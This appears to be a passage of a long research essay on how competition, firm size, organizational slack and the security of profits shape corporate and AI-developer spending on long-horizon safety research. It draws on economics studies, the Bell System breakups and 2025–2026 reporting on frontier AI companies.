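Some research helps with both safety and capability, which makes *k* negative. Suppose a method that gets models to follow instructions more faithfully also makes them more useful. A stronger race for capability would then lead to more safety work, even if *R* stayed the same.

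A full version would also need to include at least the harm to outsiders, which *R* leaves out, and the way capability changes the danger. A more capable AI model may need more safety work just to remain as safe as the last one, so safety work could rise while the world became less safe. Models of AI races make the choice between speed and safety explicit (*How the number of racing developers affects speed and safety*).

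There is a little evidence on how competition affects the kind of research firms do, as well as the amount. *Competition Laws and Corporate Innovation* (Levine, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studied firms in 68 countries from 1991 to 2015. Where competition laws were stricter, firms produced more patents of their own, and those patents were more exploratory and drew more citations. This counts against the idea that competition pushes companies toward timid, short-term projects. However, the finding is an association, and companies still expect to profit from exploratory patents.

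### The Nobel prize in the antitrust debate

In 2025 Aghion and Howitt shared half of the Nobel prize in economics for their theory of growth through creative destruction. Within days, writers on antitrust cited the prize in support of opposite policies.

The Sling's *Deciphering the Meaning of This Year's Nobel Prize in Economics* treats the prize as support for stronger enforcement. It cites Aghion's remark to the *New York Times* that competition policy should keep AI innovators from stifling their rivals. It also uses the 2005 curve to argue that monopoly can hold back innovation, giving the example of a search monopolist that favors its own AI tool. But the curve provides little evidence about monopolists, because the least competitive industry in the British data had a margin of only 13 percent, and any conclusion about much higher margins is extrapolation.

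Brian Albrecht, chief economist of the International Center for Law & Economics, drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Contestability matters more than concentration* (Economic Forces, 2025). In Aghion and Howitt's 1992 growth model, firms take turns being the monopolist. The profit motivates research, and the threat of displacement keeps it going. Albrecht concludes that authorities should protect newcomers' ability to challenge a leader and pay less attention to market shares. He adds that a model's implications don't depend on what its authors tell reporters about AI.

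He is right about that, and the 2005 model supports him on concentration too. A level industry has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 5,000, and an unlevel one has 10,000 because the leader makes every sale. In the example above, the average index rises from about 7,900 to about 8,700 as competition goes from weakest to strongest, so high concentration can result from strong competition.

But the inverted U doesn't justify leniency toward firms with market power, as Griffith and Van Reenen say plainly. They cite a former chief economist at the European Commission's competition department, who holds that the most disputed mergers tend to occur in markets where competition is already weak, on the rising part of the curve. Aghion doesn't call only for more competition, either. Dawn's *Trio win Nobel economics prize for work on innovation* (2025) reports that on the day of the prize he urged Europe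 to reconcile competition policy with industrial policy in fields that included AI.

The prizewinning work gives reasonable support to keeping AI markets open to challengers, which The Sling and Albrecht both favor. It does not support the idea that a developer safe from challengers would do more research, since Albrecht writes that a monopolist facing no threats can coast. Neither the 1992 model nor the 2005 model includes a product that can harm people who never bought it.

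## What studies find about firm size, concentration and research

The inverted-U studies measured competition by profit margins. In an older and larger body of work, economists have tested whether big firms, or firms in concentrated industries, do more research. Gilbert reports that in 1994 Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole called this the second most tested hypothesis in their field. Most of these tests measure the amount of research. The type matters more for long-horizon safety research, and there is much less evidence on type.

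### Firm size

Clancy writes in *The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation* that when a company's sales double, its research spending roughly doubles too. Research intensity (research spending divided by sales) is therefore about the same in large and small firms.

Cohen, Levin and Mowery (1987), in *Firm Size and R&D Intensity*, tested whether size affects research intensity, using Federal Trade Commission data on 2,494 business units belonging to 345 American manufacturers. Among the units that did research, the sizes of the unit and its parent company together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in research intensity, while industry explained nearly half. Larger units were more likely to do some research, but among those that did any, size made no difference to intensity. Almost all the firms were among the country's 1,000 largest, so the study provides little evidence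 about start-ups.

Other studies found that large firms produce fewer innovations per research dollar, and many economists concluded that size brings no advantage. Cohen and Klepper disagreed in *A Reprise of Size and R&D* (1996), where they explained both patterns by cost spreading, a larger firm's ability to apply a discovery to more output.

Suppose one research project costs $8,000 and another costs $500,000, and each would take $1 off the cost of making a car. A firm that sells 10,000 cars will do only the first. A firm that sells a million will do both, spending $508,000 to save $2 a car. The large firm cuts the cost of each car by much less per research dollar than the small firm does, but it saves almost $1.5 million after paying for the research. Clancy points out in *Big firms have different incentives* that spreading research costs over more sales pushes large firms toward improving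 their methods, so some of their results may be hard to see from outside.

An AI developer with many users has a reason to pay for a more reliable model because its sales volume is high. Two developers can both have high sales volumes while competing fiercely with each other.

Gilbert describes a companion study by Cohen and Klepper of research on production methods. Research spending tracked the sales of the business unit, and the sales of the whole company explained almost nothing more. If research depended on steady income from elsewhere in the company, the size of the whole company should have mattered. The finding counts against the premise that slow research needs money that rivals cannot compete away, at least for this type of research.

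### Concentration

Simple comparisons between industries suggest that research is highest at moderate concentration. In 1985 Levin, Cohen and Mowery found that research intensity rose with the combined market share of an industry's four largest firms, peaked when that share was 50 to 60 percent, and then fell. The rate at which firms introduced innovations followed the same pattern. But the effect of concentration shrank sharply when they added survey measures of appropriability (how well firms can profit from their own innovations) and technological opportunity (how much an industry can draw on new science and on advances by its suppliers and customers). Two years later, Cohen and colleagues thought it "probably unwarranted" to conclude that concentration favors research.

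Chipmakers have more to discover than cement makers. If the industries with the most to discover also happen to be moderately concentrated, moderate concentration will look like a cause of research. In John Scott's 1984 study of 437 firms, the link between concentration and research disappeared once he allowed for differences among firms and industries. *Innovation Rivalry* (Scott and Scott, 2014) cites a later survey, *Fifty Years of Empirical Studies of Innovative Activity and Performance* (Cohen, 2010), for the same pattern across the literature.

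Research also changes concentration. Gilbert gives the example of commercial aircraft, where successful innovation made some manufacturers grow while others declined. In steel and cement, new processes raised the smallest efficient scale of production, which left room for fewer firms. A leading AI developer's market share could likewise result from its research.

Some recent work does support Schumpeter. Cavenaile, Celik and Tian (2023), in *Are Markups Too High?*, built a model of the American economy in which each industry has a few large firms and many small ones, and fitted it to data from 1976 to 2004. They calculated what would have happened after 1994 if small firms had kept competing as hard as before. Prices would have been closer to cost, which on its own would have raised welfare by about 4 percent. But lower profits would have discouraged research and cut the growth rate by a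 fifth, leaving welfare 7.6 percent lower overall.

That estimate depends on the model, which leaves out harm to outsiders. It also isn't an argument for having fewer large firms. Cavenaile and colleagues found that markups (the gap between price and cost) rose mostly because small firms became weaker competitors. Reduced competition among the large firms contributed much less.

### What happens when competition changes

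Following one industry over time doesn't solve the problem either. From 1975 to 1985, three main suppliers sold built-in dishwashers in the United States, and inventors received about 80 dishwasher patents a year. By 2004 there were more suppliers, some of them European, and about 300 patents a year. Gilbert thinks this proves very little, because the technology had also changed and the European firms brought new ideas as well as competition.

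Economists have therefore looked for changes in competition that come from outside an industry, such as China's growth as an exporter. Griffith and Van Reenen describe two studies of this growth that reached opposite results. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016) studied firms in 12 European countries and found that those facing more Chinese imports cut jobs but increased their patenting and productivity. The result held when they looked only at the effect of removing import quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization. Autor and colleagues (2020) found that Chinese imports reduced patenting by American firms.

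The difference doesn't seem to come from the method, because the American method also gives a positive result on European data. Both groups suggest that European markets were less competitive to begin with, which would put Europe on the rising side of the inverted U and the United States on the falling side. This may be right, but the curve can explain either outcome after the fact, as with Hashmi's results. Bloom and colleagues also offer a different mechanism, in which firms that lose sales to imports move their idle skilled workers into innovation.

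The best evidence for the financing argument comes from price-fixing. Griffith and Van Reenen report that Kang (2020) examined every cartel prosecuted by American authorities and found more innovation while the cartels operated than after they were broken up. Kang argues that higher profits relaxed the firms' financial constraints. But Gilbert cites work on British firms by Blundell, Griffith and Van Reenen, who found no evidence that cash flow had a significant effect on innovation. They also found that more concentrated industries produced fewer innovations, although the larger firms within an industry produced more. Even if Kang is right, the members of a cartel remain separate companies, so the result is evidence that protected profits help innovation, not that having fewer firms does.

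Other economists have modeled single industries. Igami (2017) studied makers of hard disk drives from 1981 to 1998. The established firms had lower costs of innovating and a reason to innovate before newcomers did, but they still innovated less because a new drive would take sales from their old ones (Arrow's replacement effect). In a later study of the industry from 1996 to 2016, Igami and Uetake estimated that innovation increases when the number of firms rises from one to two, and again from two to three. The effect of adding firms beyond three is unclear.

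Goettler and Gordon (2011), by contrast, estimated that Intel would have innovated about 4 percent more in computer processors if its rival AMD had not existed. Processors last for years, so a monopolist has to improve on the ones it has already sold to get their owners to buy again. Buyers were still better off with AMD in the market because prices were lower. An AI developer that charges by the month or by usage doesn't have to persuade customers to replace something they own, so this reason for a monopolist to innovate is probably weaker in AI.

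A dominant firm can also stop research that others have started. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) studied drug companies that bought smaller firms with a competing drug in development. In some cases the buyer closed the project, which saved it the cost of the remaining trials and protected the sales of its existing drug. Economists call these purchases "killer acquisitions". A dominant AI developer could buy and shelve a safer method of building models for the same reason.

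### Basic and long-term research

Total research spending includes both small product improvements and projects that may take decades. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, separated the two using data from 108 firms that accounted for about half of American industrial research spending.

| Type of research | Share done by the largest firms | Share of research budgets in more concentrated industries |
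|---|---|---|
| Basic | Disproportionately large in most industries | Smaller |
| Long-term | Perhaps disproportionately large | Slightly smaller, not statistically significant |
| Relatively risky | No consistent pattern | Slightly larger, not statistically significant |
| Entirely new products and processes | Generally disproportionately small | Slightly smaller, not statistically significant |

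Basic research is positively associated with firm size but negatively associated with market concentration. Nelson's point about diversified firms would explain this, since a large firm often operates in many markets and a firm that dominates one market may not. However, the figures are more than forty years old, and the results for concentration are simple correlations that differences in technological opportunity could also explain. They do not support the idea that concentration encourages long-term research, but they are too weak to show that it discourages it.

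Becker, Hottenrott and Mukherjee (2022) give reasons to expect more research from larger firms, which can spread its cost and may be better at finding commercial uses for the results. Citing Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, they also report that corporate research has declined, as measured by the scientific papers companies publish. Yet concentration, profits and total research spending in the United States have all risen since the 1970s, according to Cavenaile and colleagues, so higher profits evidently do not guarantee more corporate science.

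The decline can't confidently be attributed to concentration, because much else changed over the same decades. Publications are also an imperfect measure of science. A frontier developer that stopped publishing would appear to have abandoned research even if it had doubled its research budget.

### The Bell System

Bell Labs, the usual example in defenses of corporate basic research, was part of AT&T's Bell System, the group of companies that ran most of the American telephone network. When the laboratory opened in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would be useful for telephones, so its program ranged from metallurgy to psychology. By 1950 it employed 6,000 people, including four future Nobel laureates in physics. Its researchers developed the transistor, the solar cell and information theory.

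The government first sued to break up the Bell System in 1949, but settled in 1956 without a breakup. Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared how often later inventions built on Bell's patents and on similar patents from other companies. They found a lasting increase in the use of Bell's patents after the settlement, but only outside telecommunications. An earlier version of the paper (2017) estimated the increase at 17 percent over the first five years. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their use of Bell's work by 32 percent, and large, long-established companies by only about 6 percent.

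In telecommunications, access to the patents did little good because Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else.

As a monopoly, Bell produced a great deal of knowledge but prevented others from using some of it. An official investigation in 1934 found that Bell controlled 9,255 patents and used fewer than half of the inventions they covered. Restricting knowledge in this way would be a serious drawback in long-horizon safety research.

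After the settlement limited Bell to selling telecommunications, Bell also shifted its own research toward that field, as Nelson's argument would predict. Its work building on its own patents declined only a little. Watzinger and colleagues think the decline was small because regulators set Bell's prices to allow it a certain return on its investment. No regulator sets AI developers' prices this way, so even a dominant developer would be less secure than Bell was.

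The government sued again in 1974, and on January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent firms that could now buy equipment from anyone. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares fields of technology in which Bell had been active with similar fields in which it had not. Patenting had followed nearly the same trend in both groups before AT&T agreed to the breakup in 1982. From then until 1990, American inventors filed about 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison would predict (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 31 percent), or roughly 1,065 extra patents a year.

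Companies outside the Bell System were responsible for the increase. About 63 percent of it came from firms that already had patents, which means Bell had been keeping out experienced companies. The inventions also became more varied, as the number of narrow patent categories with at least one new patent in a given year rose by 8.9 percent relative to the comparison fields. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar result for the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil, after which patenting in oil technology rose by about 15 percent.

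The breakup might still have damaged Bell Labs. On the day it took effect, the *New York Times* warned that the laboratory could lose funding and turn to short-term product development. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared the patents of Bell's successor companies with those of a weighted group of other large firms. The successors filed about 24 percent fewer patents than expected from Bell's earlier average, but about 37 percent more patents that ranked in the most cited tenth of their field. The 24 percent figure may be somewhat exaggerated because IBM makes up almost half of the comparison group. The government dropped its antitrust suit against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement, which could have encouraged IBM to invent more.

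This is good evidence that the breakup increased the amount and variety of invention. It is weaker evidence about long-horizon research, because basic science often produces no patent and a study ending in 1990 can miss a slow decline. Watzinger and Schnitzer also mention four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards for work at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990, but some of that work may have depended on people and equipment the monopoly had paid for.

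### Research that patents do not count

In 1934 Clarence Hickman developed an answering machine at Bell Labs. AT&T's managers kept it secret and did not patent it because they expected people to use the telephone less if they feared being recorded. Watzinger and Schnitzer see this as an example of the replacement effect. It also shows a weakness in their data, since patent counts miss inventions that companies keep secret.

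Any attempt to measure AI safety research this way would have the same weakness. Safety work that improves a product might lead to patents, but a month of testing before a release would not, and a company that discovered its own training method was unsafe would have little reason to describe the problem in a patent application. Research spending is a broader measure, but it doesn't separate safety research from capability research. It also counts the same discovery twice if two firms each pay to make it. In one model that Gilbert describes, adding competitors raises an industry's total research spending while slowing its technical progress.

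Scott and Scott avoided some of these problems by asking companies about one type of research. In a 1993 survey, 132 American manufacturers reported what they had spent on redesigning products to reduce emissions of certain toxic chemicals. In 1990, Congress had listed these chemicals for future regulation, but no law required the research. This research resembles safety research in that much of the benefit goes to people who don't buy the product. Even so, Scott and Scott expected a company to profit from being the only one with a "green" product.

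Research spending was lowest at middling levels of concentration and higher at both ends. Scott and Scott suggest that in markets with many firms, rivalry pushes each firm to keep up. They suggest that in markets with few firms, each one considers how its rivals' research would reduce the value of its own, so having fewer rivals encourages research. Larger companies spent more, and their spending rose faster than their sales. Companies that worked with other firms or received outside money for the research also spent more.

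Companies facing more competition from imports spent less on protective research. One likely reason is that foreign manufacturers didn't have to meet American emissions standards, so a domestic firm that paid for cleaner products would have struggled to match their prices. This is the clearest evidence in this section that competition can reduce protective research, but because the foreign firms weren't subject to the same rules, it supports a common rule as much as it supports concentration.

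The evidence for the U-shaped curve is weaker. John Scott analyzed the survey before he developed the theory that explains the curve, so the survey data don't independently test the theory. When Scott and Scott allowed for a second bend in the curve, they found signs of both a U and an inverted U, but neither was clear. Only 37 of the 132 companies had done any of this research.

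## Whether spare resources fund exploratory and precautionary work

In Scott and Scott's survey, companies that received outside money for protective research spent more on it. That suggests money beyond a firm's immediate needs can change what it works on. Management scholars have studied such money, which they call "organizational slack", since 1963, when Richard Cyert and James March made it part of their theory of how firms behave.

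### What counts as slack

Slack means resources beyond what a firm's current output requires. L. J. Bourgeois's 1981 definition, quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly, describes it as "a cushion of potential resources" that helps an organization adapt to pressure or change its strategy. Slack exists because managers often settle for a satisfactory result instead of looking for the best possible one. The models in the earlier sections do not include slack because their firms always make the most profitable choice.

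Some slack is uncommitted, such as cash in the bank or idle computers. The rest is absorbed, meaning it is already built into the organization as extra staff or generous budgets. *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship* (Carnes, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a related scheme that also counts a firm's unused ability to borrow.

*Open innovation search in manufacturing firms*, which followed 298 American manufacturers for ten years, found that firms with more uncommitted slack searched more widely for ideas outside the company, while those with more absorbed slack searched less widely. Absorbed slack is also harder to move, so it protects the company poorly against shocks but may protect a safety team well. Executives can't quickly turn spare interpretability researchers into product engineers, although they can quickly reassign the researchers' computers.

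### How slack could help, and how managers could waste it

Slack can keep a project going when it has no early results. Suppose a project takes eight years, produces no results until the end, and must pass seven annual reviews along the way. If money is tight and each review has a one-in-five chance of ending the project, it has about a 21 percent chance of passing them all. If there is enough slack to cut that risk to one in twenty, the chance rises to about 70 percent. Slack also protects the firm if the project fails. A company with $500 million to spare can lose $50 million on a failed project and still pay its staff.

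In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) expected managers to spend free cash flow badly. He defined it as the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders want that cash, but managers have reasons to keep it, because a bigger company gives them more power and usually more pay, and creates senior jobs for the people below them. Competition normally limits this waste, but Jensen thought competition was often weaker where firms earn large rents.

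His main example was the oil industry, where crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. Consumption then fell, and the industry needed to shrink. Its managers kept exploring instead, although what they found was worth an estimated 90 cents or less for each dollar spent. They also bought businesses they didn't know how to run, including a retailer (Mobil) and a maker of office equipment (Exxon).

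Jensen's objection is a serious challenge to the claim about secure developers, because he expected the most waste where profits are secure. It applies less well to fast-growing companies with more good projects than cash, because they have to keep returning to investors, who can then examine their plans. He also reported that share prices fell when oil companies announced more exploration but tended to rise when industrial firms announced more research, so investors don't punish all long-term spending.

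But Jensen measured waste from the shareholders' point of view. Long-horizon safety research may cost a developer more than it earns, even if its benefit to society far exceeds its cost. Such research would then count as a misuse of free cash flow under his definition, as Exxon's move into office equipment did. The higher debt he favored as a remedy would leave less money for safety research as well as for ventures like Exxon's. A developer that spends only on profitable projects will therefore do too little of this research, while one with money to spare may do more if its managers care about safety at least as much as growth.

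### What the studies found

Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, proposed that innovation rises with slack and then falls, because more slack allows more experiments but weakens the discipline that stops bad ones. They surveyed 264 departments of two multinational corporations. They measured slack by asking managers how much a department's output would suffer if it lost 10 percent of its staff's time or of its budget. The results fit an inverted U, with innovation highest at intermediate levels of slack.

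The study covered only two companies and relied on managers' own reports. However, it measured slack inside the departments that would use it, which is a better indicator of a research team's freedom than the company's cash holdings.

*A reexamination of the organizational slack and innovation relationship* found something similar among 437 manufacturers. Firms with moderately high slack of several kinds innovated most, and those with little slack of any kind innovated least. Carnes and colleagues report that Fariborz Damanpour's 1991 meta-analysis also found a generally positive link between slack and innovation, though later studies have been mixed. *Slack Resources and Firm Performance* (2004), which people sometimes cite for the same point, combined 66 studies and found a positive link between all the main types of slack and financial performance, not innovation.

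In a meta-analysis, Carnes and colleagues studied how slack, or spare resources, improves firms' performance. They found that part of the improvement came from firms with slack competing differently, for example by making more aggressive moves against rivals. If firms benefit from slack partly by spending it on competition, an AI developer with spare resources may race harder instead of doing more safety research.

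*A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations* (Greve, 2003), a study of shipbuilders, proposes that firms do more research when poor results prompt them to look for a solution ("problemistic search") and also when they have resources to spare ("slack search"). Poor results also make managers more willing to risk launching what the research produces. Greve (2007) added that the two kinds of search differ in how they affect the exploration of new capabilities, which is riskier and less routine than improving existing ones.

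If a model leaks customers' data, its developer will look for the cause whether or not it has slack. Precautionary work on dangers that models may pose in five years has no such failure to prompt it, so it depends much more on slack. But research funded by slack has no particular direction, and researchers with free time may prefer to make models more capable.

*Cost reduction vs innovative search in R&D* found that research spending rose steadily with a firm's performance relative to its peers, which suggests that struggling firms tend to cut research to save money. This is some of the better evidence that comfortable firms do more research, although it doesn't separate ambitious research from routine product development.

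### Whether developers have slack, and who controls it

Spare resources help a safety team only if the developer has some, the people who control them are willing to spend them on safety, and those people choose safety over other uses.

In October 2026 Anthropic had $131 billion on hand out of the $141 billion it had raised, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time. Much of the cash may therefore be a reserve against the compute commitments.

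Spare compute is harder to find. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that serves research, customers and internal needs, and notes that demand has historically exceeded capacity. In that case, more compute for safety research has to come from customers or capability research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an illustrative breakdown in which 7 percent of a developer's compute is idle. The idle share stays at 7 percent when they shift compute toward safety and customers, so they evidently don't treat it as a reserve that a safety team could use.

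The best evidence on control concerns OpenAI. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (Irish Times, 2026), a Financial Times report based on accounts from ten current and former employees, describes researchers applying to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said researchers who didn't work on language models were often refused credits or received too few to test their ideas. Jerry Tworek, who had led work on models' reasoning, wanted to study how a model could keep learning after training. He left in January 2026 after leadership rejected his requests for more staff and computing power.

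OpenAI's chief research officer replied that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute. Both accounts could be true, because a company can have a great deal of compute for long-horizon research and still leave a particular researcher without any. The research the officer described was leading toward an automated researcher, and such work can be long-term without being about safety. Tworek's project was about capability, so his case doesn't prove that safety researchers fared the same way.

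Formal control can depend on a company's charter as much as on its market position. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, while a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The directors also have a legal duty to balance profit against the public benefit. These arrangements make it easier for the company to give up some profit for safety, but they don't guarantee any team a share of the compute.

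Employees also have informal power. Fried and Mills (2026) report in *AI's rebellion phase* that a small group of leading researchers has repeatedly challenged company strategy at OpenAI and elsewhere. The companies need these people to build better models. Wright (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that in November some staff at both companies suspected their leaders cared too much about winning the race to worry about whether their internal systems were safe.

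A company can also give slack directly to its staff. 3M has let employees spend 15 percent of their paid time on side projects since 1948 and credits the policy with the Post-it Note. Google allowed 20 percent. MIT's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?* says that few if any companies have sustained such a scheme as long as 3M, and that Google's commitment has reportedly wavered. Free time is also less useful to an AI researcher who needs thousands of chips to run an experiment.

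### A contest over 5 percent of the compute

Suppose a developer has committed 95 percent of its compute for the next quarter, and a safety team and a product team both want the other 5 percentage points. The first bit of compute is worth $60 million per point to the developer in either team's hands. Each team does its most useful work first, so the value falls by $10 million for every point the team already has. If the product team gets *x* points and the safety team gets *s*, the value of a little more compute, in millions of dollars per point, is

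product team: p − 10x

safety team: q − 10s

where *p* and *q* both start at 60. The developer does best when these two values are equal, which gives

x = 2.5 + (p − q)/20

s = 2.5 − (p − q)/20

as long as neither is negative. At first each team gets 2.5 points. Then a rival releases a better model. The developer's customers may now leave, so improving the product is worth more, and *p* rises to 90. The effect on *q* depends on the kind of safety work:

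| Situation | p | q | Product team | Safety team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's release | 60 | 60 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| After it, product-improving safety work | 90 | 80 | 3 | 2 |
| After it, long-horizon safety research | 90 | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| After it, research that may produce adverse findings | 90 | 30 | 5 | 0 |

Safety work that improves the product loses little compute because customers want it more when they can compare models. Long-horizon research is as valuable as before but loses more than half its compute. Research that may produce adverse findings becomes less attractive because customers who hear bad news can now switch to a better alternative. Release precautions mainly take time, but competition also puts pressure on developers to give up a spare month before a launch.

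If customers couldn't leave, *p* would stay at 60 and the safety team would keep its 2.5 points. This security helps because it stops the value of product work from jumping, even though the developer has no more slack than before. More slack would also help. With 10 points to share instead of 5, long-horizon research would get 3.5 points after the rival's release, more than it had at the start.

Giving the safety team control of its 2.5 points would also work. If nobody could take them back, the rival's release would cost the developer about $22.5 million in lost value, because it could no longer move 1.5 of those points to the product team. That is the price of keeping the promise, and it would be higher if the rival's model were better. (*What AI companies spend on safety and why* covers the pledges that developers have made.)

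In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and moved resources to ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that the projects he delayed included advertising and autonomous agents. The episode shows that a rival's release can quickly change a developer's priorities, but those projects were commercial, so it isn't evidence that safety work lost resources.

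Losing compute may also hurt safety research less than it seems. In Gan's numerical example, raising safety's share of all compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning about safety by only about a fifth, because Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns. Nobody has measured these effects well, and safety work that depends on large experiments would suffer more.

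### Slack from investors, donors and governments

Companies can have this slack without market power. Anthropic's $131 billion came mostly from investors, who supplied it while the company faced strong rivals. But investors expect a return, and the Irish Times report describes OpenAI as under pressure to earn enough revenue to justify its $500 billion valuation.

Loans have stricter terms. In one arrangement that Epoch AI describes, a separate company borrows money to buy chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt, and the lenders can claim the chips if Anthropic stops paying. Anthropic gets more compute, but it must earn enough to cover five years of payments. Jensen would consider that useful discipline, but it also gives executives another reason to put paying customers ahead of a research team whose results are ten years away.

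Donors can pay for work that will never earn anything, and can hire people outside the developers to do it. But Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several of the largest funders of AI safety hold much of their wealth in AI, and asks how they would cope if the leading developers lost 80 percent of their value within two years. If Chen is right, a crash would reduce donations just when the developers were cutting their own research.

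Government money depends less on how well the AI industry is doing. Grants usually run for a few years and pay for a stated project, which leaves the researcher little room to change direction. A public laboratory with a permanent budget can wait much longer for results. Governments can also create spare resources inside a private company, as American regulators did for Bell, but that required a regulated monopoly.

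## How secure the profits of frontier developers are

Frontier developers have nothing like Bell's regulated monopoly, so how long their profits last depends on how easily another firm could take their customers.

### Contestability and sunk costs

The economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig set out the theory in *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982). In a perfectly contestable market, a newcomer can use the same technology as the incumbent, reach the same customers, and leave without losing what it paid to get in. If the incumbent charges more than its costs, a newcomer can undercut it, collect the profit, and leave when the incumbent responds. Even a monopolist then earns only a normal return. The standard example is an airline route, because an airline can move its planes to another route.

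The theory requires low sunk costs, meaning costs that a firm can't recover when it leaves the market. Suppose a leader earns $100 million a month above its running costs, and a newcomer could take all of that for six months before the leader cut its price, collecting $600 million. If entry costs $1 billion and the newcomer can sell its assets for $700 million when it leaves, it gains $300 million. If it can recover nothing, it loses $400 million, so it stays out and the leader can keep its price high.

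A market is contestable in Baumol's sense only if entrants can recover their costs when they leave, and frontier AI meets this requirement badly. A developer can resell its chips, but the model it trained loses most of its value once better ones appear. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, still called the frontier contestable "for someone willing to spend the requisite sum". Their example was xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023 and which had a model in the top three within 17 months. This shows that entry is possible, but Musk could not have recovered the money spent on the model if it had failed, so the frontier isn't contestable in Baumol's sense.

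Unlike newcomers, existing developers have already paid for their chips, staff and models, so going after a competitor's customers costs them little more. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile by an investment research firm, describes customers that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is better. High sunk costs therefore keep most newcomers out of the frontier but don't protect the leader from existing rivals.

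### What the risk of displacement does to slow research

A firm discounts a distant payoff for interest, and again for the chance that it will have lost its position by the time the payoff arrives. If it collects only while it still leads, a payoff of $1 in *T* years is worth

V = e^(−(r + h)T)

today, where *r* is the interest rate and *h* is the yearly rate at which leaders lose their position. With interest at 10 percent:

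| Time until the payoff | Displacement risk of 5% a year | Displacement risk of 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 99% | 95% |
| 2 years | 74% | 30% |
| 5 years | 47% | 5% |
| 10 years | 22% | 0.2% |

The risks are continuous rates, so a risk of 50 percent a year means that a leader keeps its position for two years on average and has a 39 percent chance of losing it within any one year. To justify spending $100 million on a result five years away, the more secure leader must expect it to bring in about $212 million, and the less secure leader about $2 billion.

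The security of a developer's profits matters enormously for long-horizon safety research, at least for the part of its value that the developer could keep, but hardly at all for work that pays off within a month, which includes many product improvements.

The formula is too pessimistic if a displaced developer can sell its research. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a struggling developer, and paid $650 million in a licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra report similar deals between Amazon and Adept, and between Google and Character.ai. If a developer facing the 50 percent risk expected to recover half the payoff this way, the five-year result would be worth 33 percent of its full value instead of 5 percent. But a buyer will pay little for a safety result that has already been published.

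A displaced leader may also regain its lead. If that takes four years on average, the same result is worth about 21 percent. Research can itself lower the risk of displacement, which the formula treats as fixed. Schumpeter's large firms did research for that reason, although a safety program with no effect on sales wouldn't protect a firm's lead.

### How few developers there are, and how often the lead changes

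Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023, OpenAI received 39 percent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 percent and Google 7 percent. These three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,470. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two companies as one seller raises the index to 4,810.

Revenue shares for 2026 are harder to compare. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that Anthropic appears to book some sales through cloud platforms at the full price, while OpenAI books certain cloud sales after the platform's cut. If a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $20, the first method gives $100 of revenue and the second gives $80. The market still has few sellers. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds "meaningful concentration"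 among model developers and among the companies that supply their chips and data centers.

The lead in model quality changes hands quickly. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count four developers with a plausible claim to the world's best model within two to three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. That means the leader changed at least three times, or at least once a year. At that rate, a payoff five years away is worth less today than half a percent of its eventual value.

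A leading model's advantage can also be small. According to Korinek and Vipra, in September 2024 people comparing anonymous answers from two models preferred the top-ranked model to the second-ranked about 52 percent of the time, and to the fifth-ranked about 57 percent of the time. OpenAI regained first place within about a week of losing it to Google.

Customers switch developers more slowly than the rankings change. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, in which Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, almost three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. One change of leader in that time suggests a displacement rate of about 0.3 a year, which would make the five-year payoff worth about 14 percent, though a single event is weak evidence for any rate.

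ChatGPT still leads among consumers. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 30 percent of American internet users will use ChatGPT weekly in 2026, compared with 21.8 percent for Gemini and 5.4 percent for Claude. So a developer can keep its customers for at least a while after its model stops being the best.

### What holds customers in place

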